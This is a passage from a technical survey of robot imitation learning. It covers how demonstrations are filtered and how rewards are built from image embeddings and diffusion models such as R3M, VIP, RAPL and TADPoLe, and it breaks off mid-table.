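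The value of very broad pretraining is less settled. In *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026), a policy with large-scale pretraining across different robots succeeded in 20% and 18% of attempts at two simulated tasks, while one trained instead on several tasks from the target setting succeeded in 38% and 39%. The paper attributes the difference to the large mixed datasets, which contain many poor samples and incompatible kinds of action.

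### Why a set can be too clean

Black and colleagues wanted messy data in pretraining because they found that a policy trained only on the high-quality set is brittle and doesn't reliably recover from mistakes. Good demonstrators make few mistakes, so that set contains few examples of recovery.

A policy's own actions determine what it sees next, so one error can lead to larger ones. If the gripper ends up a centimetre to the left of where any demonstrator had it, the policy has no close examples for that position. Its next action is then likely to be worse, which takes it further away still. Researchers call this compounding error. *EgoRecovery* (2026) describes how policies trained only on successes typically do well from clean starting positions but get worse once they drift away from the demonstrated states.

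A bound used by Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, makes the problem more precise. Let $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ be the distributions of states that the policy and the expert visit over $T$ steps. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \Vert \rho_E) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t)\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi^t}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_E(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

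The factor $T-t$ is the number of steps remaining, so earlier disagreements with the expert count more. The average on the right is over states that the policy visits, whereas ordinary imitation training averages over states that the demonstrators visited. Ordinary training can therefore reach a very low loss without improving the policy in any other state.

π0.7, a later Physical Intelligence model (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), controls most of its robots at 50 actions per second and can execute 25 actions before planning again. At that rate, it makes two plans a second, or 600 in a five-minute task. For a rough estimate, suppose each plan has a probability $\epsilon$ of a slip, the policy recovers from a slip with probability $r$, and a single unrecovered slip ruins the attempt. The chance of success over $n$ plans is then $(1-\epsilon(1-r))^n$.

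| Slips per plan | Slips recovered | Success, 5-minute task | Success, 20-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 in 10 | 55% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 55% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10 | 94% | 79% |

Learning to recover from nine in ten slips helps exactly as much here as making slips ten times rarer. Real tasks are less uniform, since much of the risk comes from a few difficult moments such as grasping. But a policy that is right 99.9% of the time still fails most long tasks if it can't recover.

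There are several ways to get examples of recovery. In DAgger, an older method summarised in *PGDG* (2026), the current policy acts and an expert supplies the correct actions for the states it reaches. *RaC* (2025) keeps ordinary imitation learning but has people record many more demonstrations of recovery and correction. *EgoRecovery* uses recordings of people recovering from errors with their own hands. These can teach a policy when to back off and retry, but the exact movements still come from robot data. *PGDG* itself starts from one demonstration and generates physically checked recoveries around it.

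Selection can easily remove examples of recovery from mistakes. A limit on episode length, like the one in *π0.5*, probably discards many recordings in which the operator dropped something and picked it up again, because those take longer. The *GR-RL* filter removes only the actions within a recording that lead into a mistake, where the critic's estimate falls. It should keep most of the recovery, where the estimate rises.

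### Scoring demonstrations automatically

Three methods from 2025 score each demonstration and keep the best. All three are designed for datasets in which every demonstration completed the task, so they select which successful demonstrations the policy should imitate.

The method of Hejna and colleagues, DemInf, needs only the recordings. It favours demonstrations that contribute to high mutual information between states $S$ and actions $A$:

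$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The second term rewards actions that are easy to predict from the state, and the first prevents a robot that always does the same thing from getting a high score. To estimate this from a few hundred demonstrations, Hejna and colleagues first compress the states and short sequences of actions into small vectors. For each state-action pair they find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where two pairs are close only if both their states and their actions are. They count how many other states, $n_s$, and how many other actions, $n_a$, lie within that distance. The pair's score is

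$$-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$$

up to constants, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. If many recordings pass through similar states but continue with different actions, $n_s$ is large and the score is low. A demonstration's score is the average over its steps. On Can, a simulated task of moving a can between bins, training on the best-scoring demonstrations beat training on all 300 by over 10%.

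Nothing in that score depends on whether a robot can actually reproduce the behaviour. Demo-SCORE, which Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, finds out by running the policy:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, and save copies at several points during training.
2. Let each copy attempt the task, and label every attempt a success or a failure.
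3. For each copy except the last, train a small classifier on its attempts. From the robot's state at a single moment, the classifier predicts whether the attempt succeeds. Keep the classifier that predicts the last copy's attempts best.
4. Average its predicted probability of success, $q(s_t)$, over each demonstration. Keep the demonstration if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(s_t) > \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the average prediction over the attempts used to train the classifier.

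5. Train the final policy on what remains.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot puts a square nut on a peg, using six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations. The filter removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture, and average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. Without the check against the last copy's attempts, average success was 88.5%. On four real tasks, with 30 trials each, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points. When the task was picking a strawberry from a cluttered platter, the filter mostly removed demonstrations that approached from above. Those had worked for the human operators, but the policy couldn't reproduce them reliably.

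Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, also run the policy, but they trace each outcome back to the demonstrations behind it. They use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining it. For a demonstrated step $(s,a)$ and a step $(s',a')$ that the policy took, the influence is

$$\Psi_a = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^\top\, G^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(s,a)$$

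where $\ell$ is the imitation loss and $G$ is the matrix of its second derivatives over the whole dataset. A positive value means that more weight on the demonstrated step would have made the policy's action more likely. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ adds these up over $m$ attempts:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a$$

with $R(\tau)=1$ for a success and $-1$ for a failure. Demonstrations that pushed the policy towards what it did in failed attempts get low scores, and Agia and colleagues remove those with the lowest.

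The bookshelf task shows why the tracing can matter. A robot has to pull a book off a shelf horizontally when nothing lies on top of it, and vertically when another book does, because a horizontal pull would make the upper book fall. Most demonstrations of the horizontal pull had a white background. The policy learned to choose how to pull based on the background, and in tests against white it succeeded only 44% of the time. Filtering out half of the demonstrations, chiefly horizontal pulls against white, raised this to 84%. Demo-SCORE did worse because its classifier associated failure with the stacked book, which was present when attempts failed but didn't cause the failures.

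Agia and colleagues also compared their selections with human quality labels on simulated tasks. DemInf kept the demonstrations that people had rated highest, yet policies trained on the *CUPID* selections did as well or better. Human judgement was therefore a better guide when applied to the outcome than to the demonstration. Finetuning π0 on the selected sets also improved its performance, so broad pretraining had not prevented bad demonstrations from harming that model. *ATHENA* (2026) extends this kind of scoring to π0 finetuned on many tasks at once.

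### When filtering hurts

Every filter also shrinks the dataset. *Learning from the Best* (2026) separates the effect of selection from the effect of having less data by comparing a filter that keeps the smoothest demonstrations with random subsets of the same size.

| Task | All demonstrations | Random half | Smoothest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block (200 demonstrations) | 68% | 59% | 88% |
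| Pick and place (80 demonstrations) | 76% | 55% | 76% |

On the first task, using half the data lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points, but choosing the right half raised it by 29, for a net improvement from 68% to 88%. On the second, the loss and the gain were both 21 points, so filtering produced no net improvement. With 25 trials per policy, the improvement on the first task amounts to five more successes. The pattern is still plausible, because filtering can do little for a small dataset that is already fairly clean.

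Other sets need almost all their demonstrations. On Square, another simulated nut-and-peg task, Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse, whereas on Lift, where the robot only has to raise a cube, about 15% of the data was enough. Hejna and colleagues did get better results on Square by filtering, but they used a simpler policy. The diffusion policy that Agia and colleagues used can represent several ways of doing a task, which may be why mixed data harmed it less. When a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, Hejna and colleagues got slightly better results from all the data than from the best-scoring half.

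Filtering for quality can also remove a strategy that a robot will need later. In another *CUPID* experiment, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding the bin, and the rest showed picking it up and moving it first. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. DemInf rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as lower in quality, and the policy trained on its selection kept sliding the bin. Selecting demonstrations by influence scores, which penalised the sliding demonstrations for the failures, raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

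Selection can also reduce coverage within a task. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) score training steps by their influence on a few good validation demonstrations. Keeping the highest-scoring individual steps gave them too many grasps and too few of the reaching movements that come before, so they average the scores within each trajectory and keep or drop whole trajectories. Ranking trajectories one at a time can still select many that teach the same thing. *TUCO* (2026) therefore records each demonstration's influence on every attempt separately, and uses these records to choose demonstrations that are useful and complement one another.

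Chen and colleagues recommend filtering only for the final stage of training, because it narrows the range of states a policy learns to handle. Ai and colleagues largely avoid filtering by keeping poor data and labelling it. Annotators scored the quality of episodes from 1 to 5 and marked segments containing mistakes. During training, the model's prompt included these labels and the episode's length. At run time, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. Human judgement then determines which of the learned behaviours the robot uses.

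They tested this on laundry folding by ranking the demonstrations for quality and speed, then training separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the full set. Adding lower-quality data could make the model worse when it trained without the labels, but with them performance kept improving up to the full set. They also trained one model without the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on short tasks it had not trained on.

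## Rewards from distances between image embeddings

Choosing or grading demonstrations takes people's time for every new task. A reward based on embedding distance needs just a picture of the goal, but it works only if the pretrained network places images of a nearly finished task close to that picture.

### How R3M learns its embedding

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) trains an image encoder on Ego4D, which contains more than 3,500 hours of video of people cooking, socialising and assembling things, with a short description of each clip. The training loss has three terms, which encourage the embedding to capture how a scene changes over time, pick out the objects that matter to a task, and leave out the rest.

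Write $z_i$ for the embedding of frame $i$, and $S(z, z') = -\lVert z - z' \rVert$ for the similarity of two embeddings. The time-contrastive term takes three frames from one clip, in the order $i < j < k$, and a frame $z'$ from a different clip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}} = -\log \frac{e^{S(z_i, z_j)}}{e^{S(z_i, z_j)} + e^{S(z_i, z_k)} + e^{S(z_i, z')}}$$

The loss is small when frame $i$ is much closer to frame $j$ than to the later frame $k$ or the unrelated frame. Frames that are close in time therefore end up close in the embedding.

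The video-language term uses a small extra network $G$. It takes the clip's first frame, a later frame and a description $l$, and outputs a score for whether the change between the frames completes what the description says:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lang}} = -\log \frac{e^{G(z_0, z_j, l)}}{e^{G(z_0, z_j, l)} + e^{G(z_0, z_i, l)} + e^{G(z'_0, z'_j, l)}}$$

This is small only if the score rises as the clip goes on and is higher for the clip that matches the description than for another clip. With a description such as "putting the apple on the plate", that is hard to do unless the embedding records where the apple and the plate are.

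The sparsity penalty, $10^{-5}(\lVert z \rVert_1 + \lVert z \rVert_2)$, favours embeddings with few large entries. The other two terms each have a weight of 1.

Nair and colleagues built R3M as a perception module. They froze it and fed its embedding, together with the robot's joint positions, to a small policy network trained by imitation. The policies succeeded about 62% of the time on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and fitting a ring on a peg. That was over 20 percentage points better than training the perception module from scratch and over 10 better than using CLIP's embedding. Removing the video-language term lowered the average most, to 53%. They also took a real robot arm into a graduate student's apartment and gave it 20 demonstrations of each of five chores. Over ten trials per chore, it succeeded 56% of the time with R3M and 24% with CLIP. It folded a towel successfully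 in 40% of trials with R3M and none with CLIP.

Networks trained for different purposes can also fill this role. Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Are Versatile Representation Learners for Control*, used the internal features of Stable Diffusion as input to policies. These policies had a success rate of 94.9% on five simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 90.1% for policies using CLIP. On five simulated kitchen tasks, the rates were 49.9% and 36.3%.

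An embedding that is good enough as input to a policy may not be good enough for a reward, though. A policy learns from its demonstrations which parts of the embedding to use, whereas a distance is not trained and weights every part equally. A shadow or the position of the arm can therefore affect the distance as much as the object the robot should be moving. Nair and colleagues left it to later work to find out whether R3M could supply a reward.

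### Making distance mean progress: VIP and LIV

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, tried it. For a goal picture $g$ and an encoder $\phi$, let $d(o, g) = \lVert \phi(o) - \phi(g) \rVert$ be the distance from the current view $o$ to the goal. The simplest reward is $-d(o_t, g)$ at every step. They used the change in it, which pays the robot for each bit of progress:

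$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

The test used a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, each seen from three camera angles. A planner sampled many action sequences, tried them in the simulator, and favoured those with high reward. When the reward came from R3M or from a network trained on ordinary photographs, letting the planner try more sequences often lowered the success rate. This is reward hacking, since with more search the planner got better at finding views that the embedding placed near the goal even though the task was not done.

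Their alternative, VIP, trains the encoder so that distance behaves like a value function, which in reinforcement learning is the total future reward expected from a state. VIP treats every clip as an attempt to reach its own last frame and charges 1 for each step before it arrives. If $o'$ is the frame after $o$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, the distances should then satisfy $d(o, g) = 1 + \gamma\, d(o', g)$. A frame $k$ steps before the goal gets the distance $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly $k$ for short clips. The loss, in the form given by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, is

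$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_0, g)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(1 + \gamma\, d(o', g) - d(o, g)\big)\big]$$

The second term grows when a step fails to reduce the distance enough. The first term pulls the clip's opening frame $o_0$ towards the goal, which stops the encoder from shrinking the second term by making all distances huge. Neither term uses actions, so ordinary videos of people are enough for training.

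VIP used the same video collection and the same type of network as R3M, yet in the simulated kitchen it improved with more search, from about 30% to 44%. On a real robot, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues trained policies on about 20 demonstrations per task. Some policies imitated every step equally, and others gave more weight to steps with a higher reward. These are the success rates over ten attempts:

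| Task | R3M, equal weights | R3M, reward weights | VIP, equal weights | VIP, reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 10% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Place a melon | 0% | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 0% | 0% | 20% | 90% |

The fair comparison is between the two columns for the same network, because the policy also used that network to process its images. R3M's distances helped with pushing a drawer or a bottle, so they contain some information about progress. But they added nothing on the two tasks with several stages, where VIP's distances helped most.

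LIV extends this to goals written in words. It starts from CLIP and trains on 90,000 captioned clips of people in kitchens, combining VIP's loss for picture goals with CLIP's loss, which matches an image to its caption. Ma, Liang and colleagues prove that CLIP's loss is, up to constants, a special case of VIP's in which the goal is a sentence and the video is one frame repeated. In many cases LIV could assign sensible step-by-step rewards to videos of robots, although its kitchen videos contained no robots.

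### A sentence as the goal

CLIP can also serve as a reward without further training. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task in a sentence and use the cosine similarity between the embedding of the sentence and that of the current image. If $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are the embeddings of the image and the sentence, scaled to length 1, the reward is

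$$R = \mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{g} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2$$

An image differs from a sentence in many ways that have nothing to do with the task, such as the background. The goal-baseline correction tries to remove these. The user writes a second, neutral sentence, for example "a humanoid robot" beside the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". With $\mathbf{b}$ as its embedding, the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ runs roughly from "not kneeling" to "kneeling". The corrected reward moves the image's embedding part of the way onto that line before measuring the distance:

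$$R_\alpha = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \alpha\, \mathrm{proj}(\mathbf{s}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the plain cosine similarity, while $\alpha = 1$ keeps only the position along the line, so it would discard anything relevant off the line.

In the main test, a simulated humanoid had to learn eight poses by reinforcement learning, with plain similarity as the reward and the first prompts the researchers thought of. It learned to kneel, stand, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position with a 100% success rate. Its success rate was 64% for putting its hands on its hips and 0% for crossing its arms and for standing on one leg. One of the researchers judged 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time.

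Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this humanoid, which has round feet. The other two failures are more informative, since a figure with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing. The correction fixed none of the three failures, and large values of $\alpha$ made them worse. However, it brought the reward for kneeling closer to human labels, especially with smaller versions of CLIP. In a simple driving simulation, it also made the reward rise more smoothly towards the goal once the hill had a realistic texture.

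The success rate for kneeling depended heavily on how the simulator rendered the scene and on the size of the CLIP model. With the simulator's original colours and camera the rate was 36%, and more realistic colours alone raised it to 91%. The largest public CLIP model reached 100%, while three smaller ones reached 0%, even though agreement with human labels improved smoothly with size. TADPoLe, a later method that scores behaviour with a text-to-image diffusion model, used CLIP rewards as a baseline.

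### Two paths to the same last frame

All these rewards score one image at a time by how close it is to the goal. Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of water from a table to a shelf. It can pass over an open laptop or go around it, and the owner would much prefer that it go around. The first and last images are the same for both routes. The distances in this example are invented.

| | Over the laptop | Round the laptop |
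|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal picture at each step | 10, 6, 3, 0 | 10, 8, 5, 0 |
| Reward for the last frame | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the changes in distance | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of negative distances after the start | −9 | −13 |

The final reward is the same for both trips, so a preference about the path is invisible to it. Paying for progress at each step doesn't help, because everything between the first and last frame cancels out:

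$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)\big] = d(o_0, g) - d(o_T, g)$$

This holds for any embedding, so VIP's smoother distances don't prevent it. Summing the negative distances does make the total depend on the path, but it favours whichever trip looks like the goal sooner, which here is the one over the laptop. Discounting later rewards has the same effect on the sum of changes.

An embedding could in principle solve this by placing views of a cup above a laptop far from the goal, which would make the sum of negative distances lower when the robot carries the cup over the laptop. But videos of people doing chores and captioned photographs contain no information about what this owner minds.

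### RAPL: testing embeddings against a preference

In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in simulation. Their simulated person had a known reward function, which they could use both to generate preferences and to check the results.

The first experiment used a simple two-dimensional world in which a robot pushes an object to a goal region, and the person wants the robot to stay out of an off-limits zone. One method measured the distance to the goal image in an embedding trained on 500 demonstrations. It gave high rewards to videos in which the robot cut through the zone, because the object kept getting closer to the goal.

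Their own method, RAPL, spends human comparisons on changing the embedding. It works as follows.

1. The person ranks sets of three videos from best to worst. The study used 150 of these triplets.
2. Starting from a network pretrained on photographs, RAPL retrains only the last layer, so that videos the person values similarly end up close together. For a ranking $i$, $j$, $k$, it raises the Bradley-Terry probability that $i$ is more like $j$ than like $k$:

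$$P = \frac{e^{-D(i,j)}}{e^{-D(i,j)} + e^{-D(i,k)}}$$

3. The distance $D$ between two videos comes from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way of matching the frames of one video to those of the other. If $c_{t,t'}$ is the cost of matching frame $t$ to frame $t'$, measured in the embedding, and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is how much of one it assigns to the other, then

$$D = \min_\mu \sum_{t,t'} c_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'}$$

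where every frame has to be matched in full.

4. To train the robot, RAPL matches its latest attempt to the closest of ten expert videos. The reward for frame $t$ is $-\sum_{t'} c_{t,t'}\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$, where $\mu^*$ is the cheapest matching.

The reward now depends on the whole route, since a frame from a route over the laptop has no good match in an expert video that shows a route around it. But the reward still ignores the order of the frames, so a video gets the same total when played backwards.

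In the harder test, a simulated Franka robot arm had to push two objects to a goal region, and the person wanted them pushed together rather than one at a time. To separate the effects of the embedding and the matching, Tian, Xu and colleagues used the same optimal-transport reward with several pretrained networks, including R3M. They also tried direct reward learning, which uses the same 150 triplets to train a network to output a reward for each image.

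The table gives the rank correlation between each method's reward and the person's true reward over the course of a video, averaged over 100 videos. A value of 1 means the two rewards put the moments of a video in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. In the cluttered version of the task, the person cared about the objects' shape and not their colour. In the last column, the methods that learned from preferences were trained only on videos of the Franka arm but scored videos of a different arm, a Kuka.

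| Reward | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward learning | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MVP, finetuned on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Network trained on photographs | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| MVP, trained on first-person video | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Policies trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time on the grouping task, as often as those trained with the true reward. None of the baselines got much above 10%. On the cluttered version of the task, RAPL's policies succeeded about 65% of the time, and the baselines stayed around 10% or below.

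R3M's result is more damaging because its reward could use the matching to compare the whole route with an expert's, and it still had almost no relation to what the person wanted. The problem therefore came from the embedding as well as from comparing images only with the goal.

The comparison with direct reward learning is harder to interpret, because RAPL had ten expert videos in addition to the rankings, while direct reward learning had only the rankings. R3M and the other pretrained networks had the expert videos but no rankings. Rankings and expert videos together worked far better than either alone, but the experiment doesn't show how much of RAPL's lead over direct reward learning came from the videos. Doubling the rankings to 300 improved direct reward learning, though it remained far behind RAPL. The simulated person also ranked every triplet by an exact formula, which real people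 don't do.

By the test used earlier for sorting rewards, RAPL counts as a learned reward rather than an extracted one, because it was fitted to judgements about the particular task. It is probably best seen as a way to make a pretrained embedding usable with few judgements. Policies succeeded about 45% of the time with only 25 triplets, and about 58% with 50.

### Twenty rankings on a real robot

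Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, applied the method to real policies and a real user. They trained diffusion policies on 100 demonstrations per task, which showed several ways of doing the task, including some the user disliked. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle without touching the inside, to hold a bag of chips by its edges, and to pick up a fork by the handle and lower it gently into a bowl.

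The user gave 20 rankings of the policy's own attempts at each task. RAPL adjusted the embedding to fit these rankings, then automatically generated 200 synthetic rankings of further attempts. It trained the policy on the synthetic rankings with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred actions relative to rejected ones without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Generating the rankings automatically saves time, since collecting 200 by hand takes about a day per task.

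The user then judged the robot's behaviour in 15 arrangements of each task. The table gives the share that the user approved of.

| Source of the rankings used for training | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward learning, from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
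| Direct reward learning, from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R3M with optimal transport | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so RAPL and the 100 manual rankings perform about equally overall. On two of the three tasks, training on R3M's rankings made the policy worse than it was before. In each case, the base policy could already produce the wanted behaviour, so the reward only had to select it, which is easier than teaching it from scratch.

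### Embedding rewards in 2026

Most recent work keeps the pretrained embedding but adds to the plain distance or replaces it. *RMTL* (2026) uses the goal-baseline correction with a newer image and text encoder, and describes each small stage of a task in a separate sentence, such as "a robot gripper pinching a red cube between two fingers". This reward can reflect a preference about the path if someone can write that preference as a stage. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) replaces the distance with a small network trained on top of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. The network learns to rank states in the same order as a known reward, so it needs examples with rewards.

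The plain version still has the advantage of speed. *Reward-Zero* (2026) reports that CLIP takes about 5 milliseconds to score a frame, whereas a vision-language model takes about 2 seconds to describe one. This matters in reinforcement learning, which may need millions of scores. In a small trial, CLIP recognised 13 of 18 steps forward as progress. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate a robot's surroundings, also still includes image similarity for comparison. It trains policies on the similarity between a predicted view and a goal view, alongside a purpose-trained reward and one from a vision-language model.

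A robot policy already contains an image encoder, and Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose using it to compute the reward too. Their score is high when the embedding of the final image is close to those of the final images from successful demonstrations. They would give the reward only at the end of an attempt, because similarity to the final state usually doesn't rise steadily, even in successful attempts. They have not yet trained a robot this way. They plan to check whether the score can distinguish a cube in a container from one beside it or hanging above it.

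Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, depart further from goal distance and score the movement between two views. From the last few frames and the instruction, a model trained only on successful demonstrations predicts how the embedding should change over the next half second. If $v$ is the predicted change and $u$ the actual one, the core of the reward is

$$\cos(u, v)\, \exp\!\left(-\left|\log \frac{\lVert u \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\right|\right)$$

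The cosine falls when the scene changes in the wrong direction, and the other factor falls when the scene changes too little or too much, as when a gripper misses or an object drops. Zhang and colleagues prove that a reward based only on how advanced the new state looks can't distinguish good and bad movements that reach the same level of progress, whereas this reward can if their directions differ.

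In two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, policies trained with this reward succeeded nearly every time. Policies trained with Robo-Dopamine, a reward model that scores progress, solved neither task. On 400 real-robot recordings, *Dream2Reward* separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This figure may overstate how well it recognises success, because all 166 failures came from a trained policy, while 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations. A score that only recognised human-controlled motion would also have done well. The predicted change also reflects what demonstrators usually do next. If most of them carried the cup over the laptop, a robot that carried it round the laptop could still score worse.

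## Rewards from Stable Diffusion and other generative models

Measuring an embedding distance requires something to compare a view with, usually a picture of the goal. A network that generates pictures or video has learned what normally appears together and what normally happens next, so it can estimate how well a frame fits a description or how expected the next frame of a video is. Several research groups have turned such estimates into rewards.

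*Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced TADPoLe, which trains a simulated robot with rewards from an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion. An earlier version, *Text-Aware Diffusion Policies*, describes the robot as a trainable video renderer. The robot's actions determine the frames that the simulator draws, so a text-to-image model can score those frames as if another generator had made them.

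### Denoising with and without the text

The user describes the behaviour in a phrase $y$, such as "a dog standing". TADPoLe then computes a reward after every action:

1. The simulator renders the new frame $o$.
2. TADPoLe adds random Gaussian noise $\epsilon_0$ to the frame.
3. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the phrase ($\hat\epsilon_y$) and once without it ($\hat\epsilon_\varnothing$).
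4. Two terms compare these predictions with each other and with the true noise:

$$r_{\text{align}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon_y - \hat\epsilon_\varnothing \rVert^2, \qquad r_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon_\varnothing - \epsilon_0 \rVert^2 - \lVert \hat\epsilon_y - \epsilon_0 \rVert^2$$

5. The reward is $\mathrm{symlog}(2000\, r_{\text{align}}) + \mathrm{symlog}(200\, r_{\text{rec}})$, where $\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(1+|x|)$.

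The alignment term measures how much the phrase changes the prediction. It is the squared length of the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies. Luo and colleagues expect it to be large when the model detects something in the noisy frame that fits the phrase, because the phrase then shifts the prediction towards a particular picture. The reconstruction term is positive when the phrase makes the model's prediction of the added noise more accurate. If the dog has fallen over and the phrase is "a dog walking", the phrase makes the prediction less accurate because it steers Stable Diffusion towards an upright dog.

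Symlog keeps the sign of a number and compresses large values, so 1 becomes 0.69 and 100 becomes 4.6. This lets the same weights, 2000 and 200, work for different robots and diffusion models. In a later test with a video model, a walking humanoid scored 226 with symlog and 5 without it.

The noise level matters because the alignment term vanishes at both extremes. If the noisy frame is $\alpha o + \sigma\epsilon_0$, each noise prediction implies a guess at the clean frame, $\hat o_y$ or $\hat o_\varnothing$, and

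$$r_{\text{align}} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\right)^2 \lVert \hat o_y - \hat o_\varnothing \rVert^2$$

The term is near zero at both ends of the noise range. With very little noise, the frame is still visible and the two guesses agree so closely that the term is small even though $\alpha/\sigma$ is large, while with almost pure noise, $\alpha/\sigma$ is near zero. Luo and colleagues compared one picture with two phrases, and one phrase with two pictures, and found that the reward separated good matches from bad ones in the middle of the noise range. They draw the noise level at random between 400 and 500 on Stable Diffusion's scale of 0 to 1,000.

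With a perfect denoiser, the alignment term could be large even for a bad match. Given a moderately noisy picture of a dog lying down, the denoiser should guess a standing dog with the phrase "a dog standing" and a lying dog without it. The term therefore depends on how the real network responds to phrases that don't fit, and Luo and colleagues present their account of it as a hypothesis. The reconstruction term has a firmer basis. For a perfect denoiser, averaging this term over noise draws and summing over all noise levels with suitable weights gives a multiple of $\log p(o \mid y) - \log p(o)$, which is how much the phrase raises the frame's log probability.

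Giving the alignment term more weight nevertheless worked better in the experiments. Swapping the two weights, so that reconstruction counted for more, barely changed how well the humanoid stood but reduced its walking score from 226 to 3.

### Standing, kneeling and closing windows

The simulator has its own reward function for standing, which Luo and colleagues used to check the result. The humanoid trained with TADPoLe scored 254, compared with 288 for one trained on the simulator's reward and 247 for one trained on the CLIP reward of Rocamonde and colleagues. Scores varied between training runs by about 9 points for TADPoLe and 17 for CLIP, so the 7-point gap between those two is weak evidence that TADPoLe is better.

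Most poses have no true reward, so 25 people recruited online watched one video of each trained policy and said whether it matched the phrase. They also chose whether the TADPoLe or the CLIP video looked more natural.

| Phrase | TADPoLe matches | CLIP matches | TADPoLe more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog standing | 84% | 16% | 87.5% |
| A person kneeling | 64% | 48% | 70.8% |
| A person doing splits | 84% | 64% | 62.5% |
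| A person in lotus position | 60% | 52% | 62.5% |

The result for the dog is clear, but the 62.5% figures are 15 answers out of 24, which could easily happen by chance. Each percentage also describes a single video rather than a method's usual behaviour. The CLIP figure for kneeling contrasts with the perfect success rate that Rocamonde and colleagues reported for that pose.

Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, has an objective measure of success. Luo and colleagues supplemented both TADPoLe and CLIP with a sparse success signal, which gives a reward only when the robot completes the task. Over ten tasks, the arm succeeded 50.6% of the time with TADPoLe and 25.0% with CLIP. In their appendix, they report that the success signal alone did better than either combination.

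| Task | Success signal only | With CLIP | With TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|
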